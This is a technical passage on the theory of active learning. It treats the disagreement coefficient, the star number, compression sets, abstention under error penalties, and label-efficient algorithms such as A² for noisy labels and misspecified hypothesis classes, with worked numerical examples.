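Friedman (2009) showed that θ is finite for many classes whose hypotheses vary smoothly. For certain classes of dimension m, roughly the number of parameters, Friedman bounded the ratio at very small radii by 2m^(3/2) and asked whether a better bound was possible. *A note on active learning for smooth problems* (Mahalanabis, 2011) reduced the bound to a multiple of m. With 100 parameters, the bound falls from 2,000 to about 250. Both results concern the limit as r goes to zero, when the learner is already close to the target, so they do not rule out a jump at a larger radius, like the one for narrow intervals.

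Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, examined how far the result for linear separators extends beyond the uniform sphere. The boundaries pass through the mean of the data, in three or more dimensions, and a parameter s controls how heavy the distribution's tails may be. The value s = 0 allows distributions such as the normal, and more negative values allow heavier tails. Sharma found that the behaviour of θ changes at two values of s:

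- **Above −1/(d + 1),** θ is at most of order √d · log(1/ε).
- **From −1/(d + 1) down to, but not including, −1/d,** θ can grow as fast as (1/ε)^((d − 2)/d).
- **At −1/d and below,** θ can be of order 1/ε, as it is for an interval of width zero.

The first change is caused by the position of the mean. A tail with almost no probability can pull the mean out to the edge of the main body of data. Boundaries through the mean can then cut off many separate small caps of that body, much as short intervals can sit anywhere on a line. The exponent grows with the dimension, so with ε at one in a million, (1/ε)^((d − 2)/d) is 100 in three dimensions and about 63,000 in ten.

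Decision trees had no explicit bound until Soltani Moakhar, Laoaron and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees*, supplied one. Earlier work had shown only that θ is finite for some trees under a uniform distribution. The new result concerns a dataset of n points and trees of height at most t, in which each internal node compares one feature with a cutoff. It makes two assumptions. No path from the root to a leaf tests the same feature twice, and the points fill a regular grid. Under these assumptions,

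θ = O((ln n)^t).

The paper also proves a lower bound that grows as (ln n)^(t − 1) when the height and the number of features are fixed.

Trees with two features show where the logarithm comes from. Suppose the target labels every point of a unit square 0. A tree that tests each feature once can label a rectangle 1 only if the rectangle includes a corner of the square, because each test keeps everything on one side of a line. The tree's distance from the target is the rectangle's area. A point at distances u and v from the two sides that meet at a corner lies in such a rectangle of area at most r exactly when uv ≤ r. For one corner, these points cover an area of r(1 + ln(1/r)). Dividing by r gives the ratio for that corner, 1 + ln(1/r), which is about 8 when r is 0.001.

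If a path can test the same feature twice, a tree can assign the label 1 to a thin strip anywhere in the grid, and these strips together cover almost the whole grid. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues show that θ is then at least of order n^(1/D), where D is the number of features. For a million points and two features, n^(1/D) is 1,000. The grid also matters, because if all the points lie on a diagonal, a tree can separate any single point from the rest with two tests on different features, and θ is of order n. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues can relax the grid assumption by giving the points unequal weights, as long as the largest weight is at most a fixed multiple of the smallest.

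They combine the bound on θ with an algorithm that allows for wrong labels, and the number of labels then grows with a power of ln n. That is a large improvement in the limit, but not necessarily on real datasets. The leading term contains (ln n)^(2t + 2), which is about seven million for trees of height 2 and a million points. Ignoring constants, the bound therefore exceeds the number of points. The theorem also excludes trees that test a feature more than once on the same path, as ordinary decision trees often do.

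*Interactive Machine Learning* presents NeuralCAL, a version of CAL for neural networks, and bounds the number of labels it requests using a version of θ defined for classifiers. The paper leaves a full analysis of θ for classes of neural networks to future work. If a class can fit any labels and no single input has positive probability, θ(ε) is 1/ε. This is because changing the target's label on one input gives a hypothesis at distance zero from the target, so the region of disagreement of every ball around the target contains every input.

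### Choosing inputs within the region

In *Improved Algorithms for Agnostic Pool-based Active Classification*, Katz-Samuels, Zhang and colleagues (2021) criticise disagreement-based learning mainly for treating all inputs in the region of disagreement alike, and construct an example in which this makes the learner request many labels.

The example has m shared inputs and m² private inputs, and the target labels all of them 0. Each of the m² other hypotheses assigns 1 to all the shared inputs and to one private input of its own, and 0 to the rest. With m = 100, the pool contains 10,100 inputs, and each of these hypotheses differs from the target on 101 of them, which is 1%. The ball of radius 0.01 therefore contains the whole class. Its region of disagreement is the whole pool, so θ is 1/0.01 = 100.

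If labels are always correct, one label for a shared input removes all 10,000 wrong hypotheses, but a label for a private input removes only one. Since about 1% of the inputs are shared, a learner that chooses at random from the region needs about 100 labels on average to reach a shared input. For larger m, the gap grows in proportion to m, or roughly to the square root of the pool size. Katz-Samuels and colleagues point out that the problem lies in the algorithms as well as the analysis, because any method that samples uniformly from the region performs poorly on this example.

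Their alternative is to choose the sampling probabilities that best separate the target from its competitors. They define a measure, ρ\*, for the general case in which labels may be noisy. The sampling probabilities affect how uncertain the learner's estimate is of the difference in error between a hypothesis and the best one. ρ\* is this uncertainty relative to the size of the difference, for the hardest hypothesis under the best sampling probabilities. In the example, a learner can split its requests evenly between the shared and private inputs, which keeps ρ\* below 4 however large m is. Uniform sampling gives a value of m, the same as θ.

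A second measure, γ\*, deals with the number of hypotheses. Standard analyses allow for a separate chance of error in every hypothesis, even when many of them give nearly the same labels, and so require more labels than necessary. γ\* takes the overlap into account, and in the example it grows only with the logarithm of the pool's size. The algorithm needs a number of labels of order

(γ\* + ρ\* · log(1/δ)) · log(1/ε).

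Apart from logarithmic factors, this is never worse than the best bounds that use θ.

Katz-Samuels and colleagues also tested a practical version with linear classifiers on four two-class image tasks, such as telling birds from planes. On all four, it needed many fewer labels than the competing methods to match the accuracy of a passive learner given labels for the whole pool. On a task with T-shirts and trousers, the competing methods did about as well as choosing examples to label at random. These results are weaker evidence for the theory than they seem, because most of the competitors' curves come from a single run and the code replaces the estimator in the main theorem with a simple average of the labels.

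Sharma provides further evidence that a large θ does not mean that a problem needs many labels. With unlimited unlabelled data, a learner can find a good linear separator using on the order of d · log³(d) · log(d/(εδ)) labels, even for the heavy-tailed distributions under which θ is of order 1/ε. The learner works out which direction would be most informative and skips inputs until it finds one close to that direction. This saves labels, but the number of unlabelled inputs it needs grows exponentially with the dimension, even on the uniform sphere.

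## How the hypothesis class limits the region

The disagreement coefficient depends on the target and the input distribution, and a learner usually knows neither, but it does know the hypothesis class. For thresholds, the class alone guarantees a small region of disagreement after enough labels, whatever the target and the distribution. The class of intervals gives no such guarantee. The star number, s, determines whether a class has this guarantee and how strong it is.

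### The star number

Hanneke and Yang defined the star number in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*. Choose one hypothesis in H as the centre, and choose a set of inputs. The inputs form a star set if, for each of them, H contains a hypothesis that differs from the centre on that input and agrees with the centre on all the others in the set. In symbols, the inputs x₁, …, x_m form a star set with centre h₀ if H contains h₁, …, h_m such that

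DIS({h₀, h_i}) ∩ {x₁, …, x_m} = {x_i} for every i.

The star number s is the size of the largest star set, over all choices of centre and inputs. If H has arbitrarily large star sets, s is infinite. Each h_i may differ from the centre on any input outside the set. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes s roughly as the number of "singletons" that fit into a class, meaning rules that each make one exception to a common default.

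For thresholds, the star number s is 2. Two points on either side of the cut form a star set, because the cut can move just past either one without reaching the other. Three points cannot form a star set, because at least two lie on the same side of the cut, and the cut cannot move past the farther one without also passing the nearer one.

The star number s is infinite for intervals. For any number of points, let the centre be a short interval that contains none of them. A short interval around any one of the points then changes that point's label and no other. The star number is also infinite for straight lines in the plane. If the points lie on a circle and the centre is a line that misses the circle, another line can separate any single point from the rest.

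Excluding very short intervals makes s finite. Suppose inputs lie between 0 and 1 and every interval must have width at least w. Points slightly more than w/2 apart form a star set, because an interval of width w centred on one of them stops short of its neighbours. About 2/w such points fit. A much larger star set is impossible, because an interval can contain a point but neither of its neighbours only if those neighbours are more than w apart. Hanneke and Yang prove that s is between 2/w, rounded down, and two more than that. For w = 0.1, s is between 20 and 22.

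The star number is at least the VC dimension. If H can label d inputs in every possible way, some hypothesis labels them all 0, and for each input another hypothesis labels that input 1 and the others 0. The d inputs therefore form a star set.

No function of the VC dimension d bounds the star number s from above. For example, the class of rules that label at most one of N inputs 1 has VC dimension 1, because no rule labels two inputs 1. But all N inputs form a star set around the rule that labels everything 0, so s = N, which can be as large as we like. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2024) uses the same construction on the natural numbers, where s is infinite.

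### Leaving one example out

The star number limits the region of disagreement. To show this, we draw n + 1 inputs independently from P and label them with the target. We then hide one label and consider the version space that the other n labels leave. We call the input with the hidden label critical if it lies in the region of disagreement of that version space, meaning that the other labels do not determine its label.

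1. If an input is critical, some hypothesis fits the other n labels and gets this one wrong. That hypothesis differs from the target on the critical input and agrees with it on the other n.
2. The critical inputs therefore form a star set with the target as its centre, so there are at most s of them. There are also at most n + 1, the number of inputs.
3. All the inputs come from the same distribution, so the last one is as likely to be critical as any other. Its chance of being critical is the expected number of critical inputs divided by n + 1.
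4. The last input is critical exactly when it falls in the region that the first n labels leave. Its chance of doing so is the region's expected probability.

Writing V for the version space after n labels, we get

E[P(DIS(V))] ≤ min(s, n + 1) / (n + 1).

Hanneke (2015) gives a version of this argument in *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms*. The bound holds for every distribution and every target in H. The third step fails if the new input comes from a different distribution, so the bound does not apply to inputs from Q.

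For thresholds with n = 99, the bound is 2/100, or 2%. Among 100 labelled points, only the rightmost 0 and the leftmost 1 are critical. If we hide any other label, the remaining 99 determine it. When inputs are uniform and the cut is well inside the interval, the expected width of the gap is almost exactly 2%, so the bound is nearly tight. For intervals of width at least 0.1, s is at most 22, so the bound with 99 labels is 22%, and lowering it to 2% takes 1,099 labels.

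The same argument lets us estimate the region's expected probability when s is unknown. A training input is critical if some hypothesis in H fits the data after flipping only that input's label. The fraction of critical inputs in a training set of n + 1 is an unbiased estimate of the region's expected probability after n labels. Checking an input requires one of the two fits in the double fit described earlier, so the check is only as reliable as the fitting procedure.

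### How large the region can stay

Jiang (2026), in *Answer or Abstain*, proves a lower bound that matches the upper one up to a constant. For some distribution and target, a learner that may abstain but never err must abstain on an expected share of inputs of at least

min(s, n + 1) / (2e(n + 1)).

Since e is about 2.718, this is roughly 18% of the upper bound. The region of disagreement is at least as large, because a learner can avoid all errors by abstaining there. The result covers every class except trivial ones, in which no two hypotheses agree on one input and disagree on another.

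The region can stay this large when s is infinite because there is then a star set of n + 1 points for every n. Suppose these points have equal probability and the target is the centre. Any point missing from the n training inputs is in the region, because the labels fit both the centre and the hypothesis that differs from it only at that point. Each point is missing with probability (1 − 1/(n + 1))ⁿ, which is always above 1/e, or about 37%. With intervals, the region can therefore have an expected probability of about 37% after 99 labels if the inputs are spread evenly over 100 points, and about 37% after a million labels if they are spread evenly over a million and one.

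If s is finite and n is larger than s, we can give s − 1 of the star points a probability of 1/(n + 1) each and give the last one the remaining probability. The expected probability of the region is then at least (s − 1)/(e(n + 1)), so it shrinks no faster than 1/n.

These distributions change with n. Under one fixed distribution, the region may still shrink even if the star number is infinite. For example, if inputs are natural numbers and each rule assigns the label 1 to at most one of them, the region for the all-0 target consists of the numbers that have not yet appeared in the sample. Their total probability goes to zero as the sample grows, though it can do so very slowly. But if inputs are uniform on a line and the target is an interval of width zero, the region's probability stays at 1 however large the sample is.

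All of these figures are averages over training samples, and an unlucky sample can leave a larger region. Hanneke proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the region has a probability of at most

(21s + 16 ln(3/δ)) / n.

Jiang lowers Hanneke's bound to 6.33(min(s, n) + ln(2/δ))/n. For 95% confidence that the region for thresholds contains at most 1% of inputs, Hanneke's bound requires about 10,800 labels and Jiang's about 3,600. A direct calculation for uniform inputs gives about 475, so the constants are still quite loose.

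### When a learner may sometimes be wrong

A learner that abstains throughout the region never makes a mistake, but it may abstain very often. Jiang studies what happens when mistakes are penalized instead of forbidden. The setting comes from a proposal for scoring language models, in which a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold. At t = 0.9 a wrong answer loses 9 points, so answering is worthwhile only if the answer is at least 90% likely to be right.

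Compared with a perfect score, a learner loses 1 point for an abstention and K = 1/(1 − t) points for an error, which is 10 points at t = 0.9. Jiang asks how small a learner can make its expected loss after n correct labels, in the worst case over distributions and targets.

At t = 1, errors are forbidden and the star number determines the loss, as in the two bounds above. When t is at most 1/2, the VC dimension determines it, and the smallest achievable loss is of order K · min(d, n + 1)/(n + 1). Abstaining never helps in this range, because guessing by coin toss gives an average loss of K/2, which is no more than the loss of 1 for abstaining.

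Between those values, intervals do far better than their infinite star number suggests, because the best cost is proportional to K/n once n is large compared with K. Moving t from 0.9 to 0.99 makes this cost about ten times larger, but it still falls as labels are added. A learner that has seen only 0s can answer 0 everywhere and accept the small risk that it has missed a short interval. At t = 1 it cannot take that risk, so no number of labels guarantees a low cost.

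One might hope that d and s together would settle the cost at these intermediate thresholds, but Jiang shows that they do not. Here is one instance of the construction:

- In the first class, 99 inputs can have any labels, and at most one of another 1,000 inputs has the label 1.
- In the second class, at most 100 of 1,099 inputs have the label 1.

Both classes have VC dimension 100 and star number 1,099. Suppose t is 0.9, so an abstention adds 1 to the loss and an error adds 10, and we hide each of the 1,099 labels in turn and add up the losses. In the first class, a learner can abstain on the 99 free inputs and answer 0 on the rest unless it has seen a 1 there. It makes at most one error, so its total loss is at most 99 + 10 = 109. In the second class, answering 0 could produce 100 errors and a loss of 1,000, and no strategy can guarantee a total below 500.

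A structure that Jiang calls a panel system determines the cost up to a constant factor. It consists of some sets of k − 1 inputs and some sets of k inputs. Each smaller set lies inside at least a of the larger ones, and each larger set contains at least b of the smaller ones. There must also be a labelling of the inputs, called the centre, such that for each of these sets H contains a hypothesis that differs from the centre on exactly the inputs in that set. The value of the system is min(a, λb), where λ = t/(1 − t). If π is the largest value available on n + 1 inputs, the best expected cost for t ≥ 1/2 lies between π/(4e(n + 1)) and 4π/(n + 1).

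A star set is the case k = 1, where the only smaller set is empty and each larger set is a single input. Then b is 1, so the value cannot exceed λ however many inputs the star contains. A huge star set therefore does limited harm when the penalty for errors is finite. In the class with up to 100 labels of 1, the sets of 99 and 100 inputs give a = 1,000 and b = 100, so the value is 900 at t = 0.9.

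If H can give any labels to any inputs, tolerating errors does not reduce the need to abstain. The labels favour neither answer on a new input, so for t ≥ 1/2 the best strategy is still to abstain on every input that has not appeared in training. The critical inputs are then those that occur exactly once in the sample. Jiang notes that the Good–Turing estimator, a statistical method from 1953, uses their share of the sample to estimate the probability of encountering a new input.

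### Examples that fix the version space

The star number allows for the worst training set that H permits, but the actual training set may be much more informative. The version space compression set size n̂, which the previous section compared with θ, measures how informative the actual set is. It is the smallest number of training examples that leaves the same version space as the full set.

Every critical input belongs to the compression set, because the version space would be larger without its label. *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* uses this fact to relate n̂ to the region. The compression set can also contain inputs that are not critical. In Katz-Samuels and colleagues' example with shared and private inputs, suppose a training set has two shared inputs. Either label alone removes every wrong hypothesis, so neither input is critical, but the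 compression set must still contain one of them.

A compression set is a star set. Dropping any one of its examples enlarges the version space, because otherwise a smaller set would have been enough. So some hypothesis gets that example wrong and all the others in the set right. The size of the compression set, n̂, is therefore at most the star number s. Hanneke and Yang show that the largest possible value of n̂ on m examples is min(s, m).

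Since n̂ depends on the labels, a small value can guarantee a small region even when s is infinite. According to *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning*, with probability at least 1 − δ the region's probability is at most

(10 n̂ ln(en/n̂) + 4 ln(2/δ)) / n.

If a learner of intervals has 10,000 labels, at least one of which is 1, then n̂ is at most 4, with two examples for each end of the interval. With 95% confidence, the region then contains at most 3.7% of inputs, for any P and any target interval. If all 10,000 labels are 0, n̂ is 10,000 and the bound is useless. *Stable Sample Compression Schemes* (Hanneke and Kontorovich, 2020) removed the logarithm of n from the bound, leaving one of order (n̂ + log(1/δ))/n.

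### The worst case for the disagreement coefficient

Hanneke and Yang prove that the largest value of θ(ε), over all distributions and all targets in H, is

min(s, 1/ε),

and that with a floor of zero it is exactly s.

A star set again shows why θ can be this large. If the m star points have equal probability and the target is the centre, each hypothesis that changes the label of one point is at distance 1/m from the target, so the ball of radius 1/m contains all of these hypotheses. Together they disagree with the target on every star point, so the region of disagreement has probability 1, and the ratio of that probability to the radius is m.

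For linear separators in 10,000 dimensions, θ is about 250 under the uniform distribution on the sphere but infinite under the worst distribution. Hanneke and Yang find that almost all the other complexity measures in earlier work on active learning also have worst-case values equal to s, although their definitions are very different and earlier attempts to relate some of them had failed.

### Labels needed in the worst case

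*Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* also uses s to bound the label complexity of the best possible active learner. The paper takes the worst distribution and target in the realizable case and asks how many labels the learner needs for an error of at most ε. Ignoring constant factors, the number is at least

max{min(s, 1/ε), d, log(min(1/ε, |H|))}

and at most

min{s, d/ε, s·d/log s} · log(1/ε).

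The number of labels needed grows only with log(1/ε) when s is finite, but at least in proportion to 1/ε when s is infinite, much as in passive learning. In the infinite case, a star set can have nearly 1/ε points, each with a probability slightly above ε. Suppose the target is either the centre or a hypothesis that differs from it at one of these points. A label that agrees with the centre rules out only one alternative, and choosing the wrong hypothesis gives an error above ε, so the learner has to check a large share of the points.

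Active learners of intervals or linear separators thus have no advantage over passive ones in the worst case. The savings in the previous section depended on favourable distributions or targets.

The two bounds can be far apart. With s = 1,000, d = 10 and ε = 0.01, they are about 100 and 4,600 labels, ignoring constants. Hanneke and Yang show that, apart from logarithmic factors, neither bound can be improved in general using only s and d. The class of rules that assign 1 to at most ten of 1,000 inputs requires about as many labels as the upper bound allows. The lower bound is about right for a class with two kinds of rules: those that label ten particular inputs freely and the rest 0, and those that assign 1 to only one input, chosen from the other 990.

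The star number s also affects passive learning, though much less. Vapnik's bound on the error of every hypothesis in V contains the factor log(n/d). Hanneke replaces this factor with log(min(s, n)/d), which stops growing once n exceeds s. An error of order 1/n can be guaranteed for every hypothesis in V, under all distributions, if and only if s is finite. If s is infinite, the best such guarantee is of order log(n)/n, while the guarantee on the region disappears.

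### Two classes with VC dimension 1

Suppose a million equally likely inputs lie in a line. One class consists of thresholds, and its target switches labels near the middle. The other consists of the rules that label at most one input 1, and its target labels every input 0. Both classes have VC dimension 1, but the star number is 2 for the thresholds and 1,000,000 for the other class. The table shows the expected share of inputs in the region of disagreement.

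| Random labels | Thresholds | At most one 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 2% | 99.99% |
| 999 | 0.2% | 99.9% |
| 9,999 | 0.02% | 99.0% |
| 99,999 | 0.0019% | 90.5% |

Vapnik's theorem gives both classes the same guarantee on error. In the second class, every surviving rule is in fact wrong on at most one input in a million. Yet after 9,999 labels, a detector that flagged the whole region of disagreement would flag about 99% of inputs, compared with about 0.02% for thresholds.

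The same problem arises if the class is expanded slightly to include thresholds with the label of any one input flipped. The VC dimension rises only from 1 to 3, but the star number rises from 2 to 1,000,000. If the target is an ordinary threshold, every input without a label is in the region, because the flipped label could be there.

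## Noisy labels and concepts missing from the class

The guarantees so far assume that every training label is correct and that H contains the target. But labellers make mistakes, and a single wrong label can remove the target from the version space.

### One wrong label

In the earlier run of CAL on eight inputs, the target labels a point 1 if it is at least 0.62. If the labeller mistakenly labels 0.70 as 0, CAL removes every threshold at or below 0.70, including the target, and keeps only thresholds between 0.70 and 0.87. When 0.64 arrives, all the remaining thresholds label it 0, so CAL records a 0 without requesting the label. That label is wrong, but CAL never corrects it because it no longer requests labels below 0.70. With more data, the threshold settles just above 0.70, and the classifier stays wrong on 8% of inputs. Meanwhile, the region of disagreement shrinks towards zero, just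 as it would in a successful run.

A passive learner with all eight labels would notice that something was wrong, because no threshold fits both a 1 at 0.64 and a 0 at 0.70, so V would be empty. CAL can't empty V, because it requests a label only when each possible answer fits some hypothesis in V. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2010) calls this weakness brittleness, because a single mishap can permanently exclude the best hypothesis.

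### Near-best hypotheses

The usual repair is to stop demanding a perfect fit. Let a hypothesis's training error be the share of training labels it gets wrong, and keep every hypothesis whose training error is within a margin γ of the lowest:

V(γ) = {h in H : training error of h ≤ lowest training error + γ}.

This near-best set replaces the version space, and its region of disagreement replaces DIS(V). If some hypothesis fits all the labels, V(0) is the version space.

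With the wrong label at 0.70, the best thresholds make one mistake on the eight inputs. Some lie just above 0.55 and others just above 0.70. The table shows the result of allowing more mistakes.

| Mistakes allowed | Cuts kept | Width of the region |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 to 0.64 and 0.70 to 0.87 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.41 to 0.93 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.30 to 1 | 0.70 |
| 5 | All | 1 |

A wider margin admits more hypotheses, so the region of disagreement either grows or stays the same. But a margin that is too narrow may exclude the target. If the input 0.64 were missing from this sample, the cuts between 0.70 and 0.87 would make no mistakes and the target would make one, so a margin of zero would exclude the target.

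To choose the margin, let ν be the lowest true error of any hypothesis in H, counting disagreements with the noisy labels, and call the hypothesis that achieves it the best hypothesis. If H contains the target and the labeller flips each label independently with a fixed probability below one half, the best hypothesis is the target. Now suppose every training error is within G of the true error. The best hypothesis can look worse than it is by G, and a rival can look better by G, so a margin of 2G always keeps the best hypothesis. For n random labels, Hanneke gives a value of G that holds for all of H at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

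G = 1/n + √((ln(4/δ) + d ln(2en/d)) / n).

This example uses thresholds on uniform inputs, with 10% of labels flipped at random and δ = 0.05. A cut at distance t from the target has a true error of 0.1 + 0.8t, so a margin of 2G keeps cuts within about 2G/0.8 of the target. The table compares the resulting region with the average region of the version space when there is no noise.

| Labels | Margin, 2G | Region with noise | Region without noise |
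|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23% | 57% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 7.8% | 20% | 0.02% |
| 100,000 | 2.7% | 6.6% | 0.002% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9% | 2.2% | 0.0002% |

At 10,000 labels, the region is about 1,000 times larger than it would be without noise, partly because G is a cautious bound and partly because the region shrinks more slowly. The margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, apart from a logarithm, so halving the region takes about four times as many labels, compared with twice as many without noise.

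The margin doesn't affect the original ambiguity in HappyFaces. The four rules that fit the training labels agree on every training image, so they make the same mistakes on noisy labels and remain tied at any margin. If the two kinds of training image are equally common and 10% of labels are wrong, these four rules have an error of 10%, and each of the other twelve has an error of at least 50%. The region of disagreement is therefore still the cross-type images for any margin below 40 percentage points.

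A margin can also make a concept look ambiguous when the data are already starting to resolve the ambiguity. Suppose 2% of training images are cross-type, split evenly between the two kinds, and the labellers go by expression. The caption rule then has a true error of 11.6%, compared with 10% for the expression rule. The caption rule stays in the near-best set until the margin falls below 1.6 points, which takes about 50,000 labels with the standard bound for sixteen hypotheses. AND and OR are each wrong on only one kind of cross-type image, so removing them takes about four times as many labels.

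### A²

Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford (2006), in *Agnostic Active Learning*, turned this idea into A², the first active learning algorithm to work with arbitrary noise. "Agnostic" means that the learner does not assume that H contains a perfect hypothesis. A² assumes only that examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution. It works in rounds:

1. Draw random inputs from the current region of disagreement and request their labels.
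2. Calculate a lower and an upper confidence bound on each remaining hypothesis's error inside the region.
3. Remove a hypothesis if its lower bound is above the smallest upper bound.
4. Once the region's probability has halved, start a new round with a fresh sample from the smaller region.
5. Stop when the gap between the smallest upper and smallest lower bounds, multiplied by the region's probability, is at most ε.

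A hypothesis remains a candidate if the lower bound on its error is no higher than the smallest upper bound among the hypotheses. When the bounds are the observed error plus or minus G, the candidates form the near-best set with a margin of 2G, where errors are measured inside the region of disagreement.

A² can ignore inputs outside the region of disagreement because all the remaining hypotheses agree there and so make the same mistakes. Those mistakes add the same amount to every hypothesis's error and cannot affect which is best. Concentrating on the region also magnifies the differences between the hypotheses' errors. If the region has a probability of 0.1, two hypotheses whose overall errors differ by 1 percentage point differ by 10 points inside it. Balcan and colleagues point out that A² can therefore sometimes pick a nearly optimal classifier with fewer labels than it would take to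 estimate that classifier's error.

The disagreement coefficient, now centred on the best hypothesis, determines how precise the bounds must be. As in the batch version of CAL, the region halves once every hypothesis that disagrees with the best one on more than 1/(2θ) of the region's inputs is gone. When noise is low, such a disagreement produces an error gap of about the same size, and detecting it with bounds like G takes on the order of θ² labels. Hanneke's analysis gives a total of order

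θ² · d · (log(1/ε) + ν²/ε²)

for a classifier whose error is within ε of ν, leaving out further logarithmic factors.

For thresholds, Balcan and colleagues prove that the number of labels grows only about as fast as log(1/ε) when ν is below ε/16. When ν is above ε, their bound is of order ν²/ε², because wrong labels can be concentrated in the region of disagreement. If ν is 0.1 and the region's probability has fallen to 0.2, all the errors may lie inside the region, and half the labels there could be wrong. Even then, A² needs at most about twice as many labels as a passive learner that uses the same confidence bounds.

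### The algorithm of Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni

A² has to keep track of a set of hypotheses, which is rarely practical. *A general agnostic active learning algorithm* (Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni, 2007) avoids this with a version of the double fit that tolerates mistakes on requested labels. The algorithm keeps requested and inferred labels in two separate lists. For each new input x, it finds one hypothesis that gives x the label 0 and another that gives it the label 1. Both must match every inferred label and make as few mistakes as possible on the requested ones. If one hypothesis fits clearly worse, the algorithm infers the other's label for x. Otherwise, it requests the label.

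The inferred labels are more reliable than the requested ones. With high probability they all match the best hypothesis, whereas a requested label may be one of the labeller's mistakes. Requiring both fits to match the inferred labels also makes the comparison fair. Both fits then make the same mistakes on those inputs, so the unknown true labels don't affect the difference between their errors.

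"Clearly worse" means that the two error rates on all recorded labels, e₀ and e₁, differ by more than

β² + β(√e₀ + √e₁),

where β² is of order (d log n + log(1/δ))/n after n inputs. This margin adapts to the noise. For thresholds with 10,000 inputs and δ = 0.05, if one fit makes no mistakes, the algorithm rules out the other once its error exceeds about 4.5%. If the better fit has an error of 10%, the other must have an error of about 22%. As n grows, the margin shrinks roughly like 1/n in the first case and like 1/√n in the second.

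The bound on labels is of order

θ · d · (log²(1/ε) + ν²/ε²),

so it is proportional to θ instead of θ². For linear separators on the uniform sphere, where θ grows with √d, the number of labels grows as d^(3/2), compared with d² for A². Both guarantees have a computational cost, though. Finding the linear separator with the fewest mistakes is hard, and Dasgupta and colleagues warn that their proof does not cover the easier loss functions that people use in its place.

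Dasgupta and colleagues tested the algorithm on 10,000 uniform inputs, repeating each experiment 20 times. When the target was a threshold and labels were flipped at random at rates of up to 20%, the algorithm requested exponentially fewer labels than there were inputs. When the noise was concentrated around the threshold, so that labels there were nearly random, the reduction was only polynomial. When the target was an interval, the algorithm requested every label at first, as CAL does, and kept doing so for longer when the interval was narrower. In one example, with a target interval from 0.4 to 0.6, it requested 2,141 labels.

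### The cost that remains

The term ν²/ε² appears in both bounds, and Kääriäinen proved in 2006 that no active learner can avoid it in general. *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention* (Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy, 2021) shows why with an example that has only one input, whose label is 1 with probability either ½ + ε or ½ − ε. The learner must decide which label is more common, which takes on the order of 1/ε² labels, about as many as it takes to detect a slight bias in a coin. The learner can't reduce this number by choosing which inputs to label, because there is only one.

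The noise rate falls to a smaller value ν if the noisy input has probability 2ν and all other labels are clean. Choosing the wrong label for that input then adds less to the overall error, so the learner needs to detect only a bias of order ε/ν, which takes about (ν/ε)² labels. An active learner can use all its label requests on this input, while a passive learner encounters it on average once every 1/(2ν) draws. With ν = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the active learner needs on the order of 100 labels and the passive learner on the order of 1,000.

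Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, gave a new algorithm that removes the factor θ from this leading term and proved that the resulting term is optimal. Every class therefore benefits from active learning when ν is above zero, by a factor proportional to ν.

Noise may also stop the region from shrinking. Two hypotheses that tie with an error of ν can be wrong on different inputs, so they can differ on as many as 2ν of all inputs, and the region of disagreement among tied hypotheses can have a probability of up to 2θν. The bound in *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* has a matching term, which allows about 2θνn label requests for n inputs. With θ = 2 and ν = 0.1, that is 40% of inputs, however long the algorithm runs. Random label flips are less harmful because a hypothesis at distance r from the target then has an excess error of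 (1 − 2ν)r. No distant hypothesis can therefore tie with the target, and the region eventually vanishes if θ is finite.

Hanneke also analysed cases between these extremes under Tsybakov's condition, which bounds the distance between a hypothesis and the best one by a constant times a^(1/κ), where a is the hypothesis's excess error. Random label flips give κ = 1. If κ = 2 and θ is finite, A² needs on the order of 1/ε labels, ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with 1/ε^(3/2) for passive learning.

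Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy avoid the remaining labeling burden by letting the final classifier abstain. If each abstention counts as a loss of 0.49, slightly less than the average loss from guessing, the learner in the one-input example can abstain without requesting any labels. With abstention allowed at this loss, about log²(1/ε) labels are enough to learn thresholds under any distribution and any kind of noise.

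### When H does not contain the intended concept

A margin protects the best hypothesis in H. It offers no protection if the best hypothesis is itself wrong.

Suppose the HappyFaces labellers want to know whether the person is happy, and some deployment images show people smiling through tears with the caption HAPPY. The labellers would give these images a 0. No one cries in the training images, so the training labels fit the expression rule perfectly. Let H contain all sixteen rules based on expression and caption. The four surviving rules all give a 1 to any smiling face captioned HAPPY, with or without tears. The tearful images therefore lie outside the region of disagreement, even though every surviving rule labels them incorrectly.

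More training labels would not help, since the four rules already fit all of them. A wider margin would not help either. Any rule in H that gives the crying face a 0 must also give 0 to every ordinary smiling face with HAPPY, so it is wrong on half the training images. A margin wide enough to keep such a rule would also keep the rules that label everything 0 or everything 1, and the region would then contain every image.

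A larger class does help. If the rules can also depend on tears, there are eight kinds of image and 256 rules, of which 64 fit the training labels. The crying face with HAPPY now falls in the region of disagreement. So do five other kinds of image, including an unsmiling, crying face with SAD, whose label is 0 on any sensible reading. The larger class therefore exposes the mistake but produces more false alarms, and someone had to think of including tears.

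This failure, known as misspecification, differs from noise because the labels are correct. If two people relabel a noisy example, they will often correct the mistake, but they would give the crying face the same label each time. The two problems can still look alike to a learner. Suppose H contains only rules that depend on the caption, and 4% of training images are cross-type, with labels that follow the expression. The caption rule has an error of 4% however many labels arrive, just as it would if the labeller had made random mistakes. Once the margin is small enough, only the caption rule is left, and the region is empty. The training error still gives a warning, and relabelling the images that the rule gets wrong would show that noise is not the cause. If P contained no cross-type images, the training error would not give this warning.

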